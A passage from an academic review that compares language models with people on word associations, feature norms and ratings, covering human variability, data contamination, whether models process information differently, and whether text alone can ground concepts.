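The human data in these studies usually come from one particular group. According to *Machine individuality* (2026), 829 people from the University of Glasgow community supplied the Glasgow ratings, and 2,625 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied the Lancaster ratings of the senses. GPT-3's mix of property types differed from that in the CSLB norms, and *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3* suggested that the choice of participants and procedure might explain more of the difference than anything about the model.

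People within one group also differ, and not only by chance. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans about one animal or politician each. Participants answered 36 questions twice, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and repeated their answer 88% of the time. A statistical model that allowed for this inconsistency then sorted people with similar answers into clusters. The chance that two people belonged to the same cluster ranged from roughly 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

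Marti and colleagues conclude that two people picked at random will usually have different concepts, even of a common animal. They count any stable difference in answers as a difference in concepts. But two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a seal or a chicken may know the same facts about penguins and weigh them differently.

They also report an average agreement of 50% between people, and take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be right. If a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 0.5. The reported figure was as low as 33% for some concepts, so it must measure something stricter than simple agreement.

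In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. If this is typical, the average answer reflects what people think a seal is like to touch quite well, but their evaluations of seals badly. Introspective properties would then have the least clear human standard for comparison.

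Some of the variation between people is related to age. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, looked at 25 social and economic words in a large set of word associations. For ten of them, including *education* and *ethnicity*, people closer in age gave more similar answers. Chance would produce one or two such results. The correlations were small (about 0.20 or less), but they suggest that a model could match one generation better than another.

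### Why an average can be close to everybody

Suppose four people rate how emotional a word is on a nine-point scale, and answer 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average rating is 5. The four ratings are 2 points away from it on average, but 3.3 points away from one another. A model that answered 5 would therefore be closer to the people, on average, than they are to one another, even though none of them chose 5.

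The average mix of property types in the norms may not describe any individual participant. If half the participants list only feelings for *exam* and the other half list only things in the exam room, the average list is half introspective and half situational. A model that always gives equal numbers of each matches this average perfectly but resembles no participant. Marti and colleagues credit this warning about the "average person" to the psychologists Tucker and Messick, who made it in 1963.

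Durstewitz found such a pattern when comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with people on another 25 words, about violence, discrimination, mental health and technology. Each person had given the first three words that came to mind, and the model did this 20 times per word. Durstewitz put each set of three into a standard sentence, turned the sentences into embeddings, and measured the distances between them. For 22 of the 25 words, the model's answers were closer to people's answers, on average, than people's answers were to one another. There was no clear difference for *gender* and *addiction*, and for *suicide* the model's answers were further away, perhaps because developers train chatbots to respond cautiously to that subject.

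A model whose answers are close to people's must have learned something like a core of associations that people share, because random answers wouldn't be close to anyone's. But any answer near the middle of the human range would also be close to people's answers, so the result doesn't show that the model's associations are organised like any one person's.

Durstewitz also reports that human variability was about 3.4 times the model's. The ratio compares how much the distances between pairs of answers vary, not how large they are, so a group whose answers were all equally far apart would count as having no variability. The study covers only one model and uses free association rather than property listing, so its results need support from other work.

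### One typical speaker or many people?

A more direct measure is how many different answers a word gets. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* compared the first associations of about 100 people with those from 100 runs of each of three models, for 490 words. It also measured typicality, or how common a respondent's answers are among people, in standard deviations above the average human answer. The human score isn't zero because people often repeat the popular answers.

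| Respondent | Temperature | Different first answers per word | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting produced answers that were both as varied and as typical as people's. Raising the temperature made Mistral's answers nearly as varied as people's, but many of the extra answers were ones that people rarely or never give. Qwen behaved like a single, extremely typical speaker. The study links this to Qwen's size, though comparing three models from three companies can't separate the effect of size from that of differences in training.

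Typical answers score well because always giving the most popular answer maximizes agreement with individuals, even though it shows none of the variation in people's answers. For the word *beach*, 47% of people answered "sand", and the rest gave 29 other answers. Qwen said "sand" every time, so it agreed with 47% of people, while two randomly chosen people would agree less than 30% of the time.

More variety wouldn't settle the matter either, because it can come from one indecisive person or from many people with firm but different views. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, distinguished these cases by asking each respondent twice for the colour that goes with a word such as *chalk*. Each person's two choices were more alike than the choices of different people, as you would expect if individuals really differ. The researchers then tried to create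 such a population from each of ten small open models, using higher temperatures or descriptions of imaginary people with a home town, age and job.

None of the models matched human diversity. Those further trained on human or machine preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training. This gives some support to Durstewitz's suggestion that such training pulls answers towards the centre. But the training can't be the whole explanation, because the models without it were also less diverse than people.

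For ratings, the lack of individuality can be an advantage. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, collected new human ratings on four tasks and measured how many people's ratings had to be averaged to predict the published norms as well as GPT-4 did. The number was always more than one, and in some cases only two. We can't tell from this number whether GPT-4 represents many views or just the most common one, because a single person who had very typical opinions and rated consistently would do equally well.

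### Has the model already seen the answers?

A model may match the norms because its training data included them, for example in a table of how many participants wrote "is red" for apple. Such a match would not show that the model had learned about apples from ordinary descriptions, which is what these studies are meant to test. The training data could easily have included the norms, because the McRae norms have been public since 2005 and papers about norms print many examples.

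Language models have memorized some psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. These questionnaires have far fewer items to memorize than feature norms, which list thousands of properties.

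The best evidence on norms suggests that copying isn't the main reason for the match. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott compared GPT-4's ratings of iconicity, or how much a word sounds like what it means, with human ratings published in 2023, after the model's training data ended. GPT-4's ratings correlated with them at 0.63, compared with 0.48 and 0.55 for two older sets of human ratings. If GPT-4 had simply repeated the older ratings, its correlation should have been about as low as theirs. A separate test for memorised text also found no sign of leaked norms.

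Training on a lot of text doesn't automatically make a model match people. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that, without extra training, models' predictions of how memorable words and sentences are didn't correlate with how well people remembered them.

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend searching the training data of fully open models, using norms published after a model's training ended, or collecting new norms. Each of these precautions has limits. For example, companies' stated cut-off dates are hard to verify, and tests for memorised text can miss it. Researchers can also compare words from the published norms with similar words that aren't in them. If the model matches new ratings of both sets equally well, leaked answers can't explain much of the match.

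Training on human answers should mostly make a model's answers more like people's, so it is a poor explanation for the listing gap, but it could exaggerate the contrast between rating and listing. A model trained on a published table of average ratings could reproduce the numbers directly, whereas one trained on Harpaintner and colleagues' German lists would still have to translate them and produce the right mix of property types. If the ratings were in the training data, good ratings alongside poor lists wouldn't show that a model has knowledge about feelings that it fails to use when listing.

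Invented words avoid the problem completely, as in the experiments on inheritance and induction. A researcher could describe an imaginary animal in a paragraph and ask people and models to list its properties. Both would then know the animal only from text, so the test could show whether they draw the same inferences from a description, but not whether the model has what people gain from years of seeing and handling things.

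### Does a word association mean a missing concept?

Models list more verbal associations for abstract words than people do, but this doesn't by itself show that they know only how words go together and lack the concepts. According to the two-process theory, people also begin with quick links between words, and someone who says "hive" for *bee* hasn't shown any ignorance of bees. Harpaintner and colleagues' participants also gave many verbal associations, and this isn't taken as evidence that they lacked the concepts.

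People can do more than list properties. Someone who lists "hive" for a bee can also describe a bee, recognise one on a flower, and move away when it comes too close. The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguishes inferential competence, the ability to connect a word with other words, from referential competence, the ability to connect it with things. *Avoiding Conflict* cites evidence that brain damage can impair either one and spare the other. A property list mainly tests inferential competence, so even a perfect list would leave referential competence untested.

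This reply is right about people, but it isn't a general argument against models, because many of them can also do more than associate. They can judge whether a property is true, and those that process images can pick out a bee in a photograph. A fair comparison would test these abilities separately instead of guessing at them from the list. It would also test whether new information affects all of them, since a person who learns that a particular bee can't sting will change how they describe it, answer questions about it and treat it.

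The order of the answers could also help, since people's associations tend to come first. Researchers could ask people and models for fifteen properties of each word instead of four. If a model's answers also moved from associations towards situations and feelings, its short lists would mostly reflect the kinds of properties it gives first. If it gave near-synonyms throughout but did well on direct questions, it would differ from people in how it uses its knowledge. The results would suggest that the knowledge is missing only if the model also failed the direct questions.

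### Can different processes give the same answers?

A child who has memorised the times tables and a child who adds seven eights together will both answer 56, so their mistakes reveal more about their methods than their correct answers do. Trott similarly distinguishes between a language model matching people's answers and matching the representations behind those answers.

GPT-4 systematically rated opposites as much more similar than people did and overestimated how closely two meanings of a word are related, as in "red cape" and "rocky cape". Its ratings on different scales were also related differently from people's. People tended to rate more positive words as more exciting (a correlation of 0.31), while GPT-4 tended to rate them as slightly less exciting (−0.16). The model's ratings correlated positively with people's on both scales, so checking each scale separately would not have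 revealed this difference.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models often equal or surpass people on language tasks while processing language quite differently. In one example, people and models rated how natural sentences sound. Without context, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. People give less extreme ratings after reading other text, but seeing a picture hardly has this effect on them. Models did give less extreme ratings after a picture. Lappin's explanation is that people can ignore the picture, while a model keeps it as part of the context for the sentence.

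That is good evidence that models can correlate highly with people while processing information differently, but Lappin's evidence doesn't concern concepts or properties. The examples of weak reasoning come from models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, which today's leading models far surpass. Some of the differences may also come from memory rather than from a different kind of representation, as Lappin partly accepts. For example, people lose track of a sentence's subject when several nouns separate it from its verb, while large models don't.

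Lappin's view would be hard to defend if models with human-like limits on memory made the same errors as people and reacted to context in the same way. For concepts, one could change the setting, as Frassinelli and Lenci did with apples on a tree and apples at a market, and see whether the same properties appear and disappear for both people and models. If they did across many concepts, anyone who claims that models represent concepts in a different way from people would need to specify some other difference that an experiment could find.

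### Is text enough for concepts?

For Barsalou, having a concept means being able to simulate the thing. A model trained only on text has no senses or body to simulate with, so it can't have concepts in this sense, however good its property lists are. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* applies this point to chatbots, arguing that people know red by seeing it, whereas for a language model red is only "somewhere between apple, communist, sunrise, and wine".

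Barsalou objected to many neural networks for a related reason. Their connections start from random numbers, so two networks can end up with completely different internal patterns for the same thing. This is true of language models too, but earlier experiments found that different models arrange words in similar ways, and that embeddings learned from text rank animals roughly by size. So a representation can preserve relations between things in the world even if each of its parts is arbitrary. Barsalou could still answer that these relations have no meaning until something connects them to the world.

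If simulation is part of the definition of a concept, no result from a language model could count against this position, and testing text-only models for concepts would be pointless. As a theory about people, however, the position could be refuted. Evidence against it would include patients who lost the ability to simulate how things look but kept all their knowledge of how those things look. The knowledge of people born blind already counts against its strictest form.

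Researchers could also give text-only models many phrases like "rolled-up lawn", including ones that nobody has written before. If the models' answers included the same hidden parts as people's answers, Wu and Barsalou's result would no longer be good evidence that simulation is necessary.

Many researchers now think that people use both simulations and amodal symbols, depending on the task. If so, a text-only model could have part of what people use to represent concepts. This hybrid view is more plausible than the view that people use only one of the two, but it is harder to refute unless its supporters say in advance which tasks need which format.

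Other researchers put more weight on what text contains. People write about a world they have seen and touched, so their use of words preserves much of that world's structure. Ciaccio and Rinaldi note that recent models have recovered far more from language than researchers had thought possible. *Language writ large* takes a middle position. It holds that chatbots completely lack sensorimotor grounding, but that constraints in language itself may explain why they do so well without it. Even if text is enough for a learner, this wouldn't show that grounding is unnecessary in general, because the people who wrote the text had senses.

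*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing models that have grounding with models that don't. If their representations don't measurably differ, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question at hand. If they do, new human data should show which model is closer to people. This plan is sensible, but photographs provide only a small part of human experience. Pictures of lemons don't give a model any experience of their taste, so finding no difference between text and image models is little evidence about the role of taste or movement.

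The claim that text is enough would lose support if two models differed only in sensory or bodily training and the one with that training matched people clearly better on several kinds of task. The gap would also have to remain however much extra text the models were given. So far, image training has brought only small gains in the most direct comparisons. Ratings of movement are a better place to look for a lasting gap, because larger models haven't reliably improved on them. If a model's ratings improve after fine-tuning on human ratings, though, the improvement is hard to interpret. The model may have had the information all along, or, as *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* suggests, the fine-tuning may have reorganised how it represents meaning. Testing the model before and after on a different task, such as listing the movements that go with an object, would help to distinguish these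 explanations.
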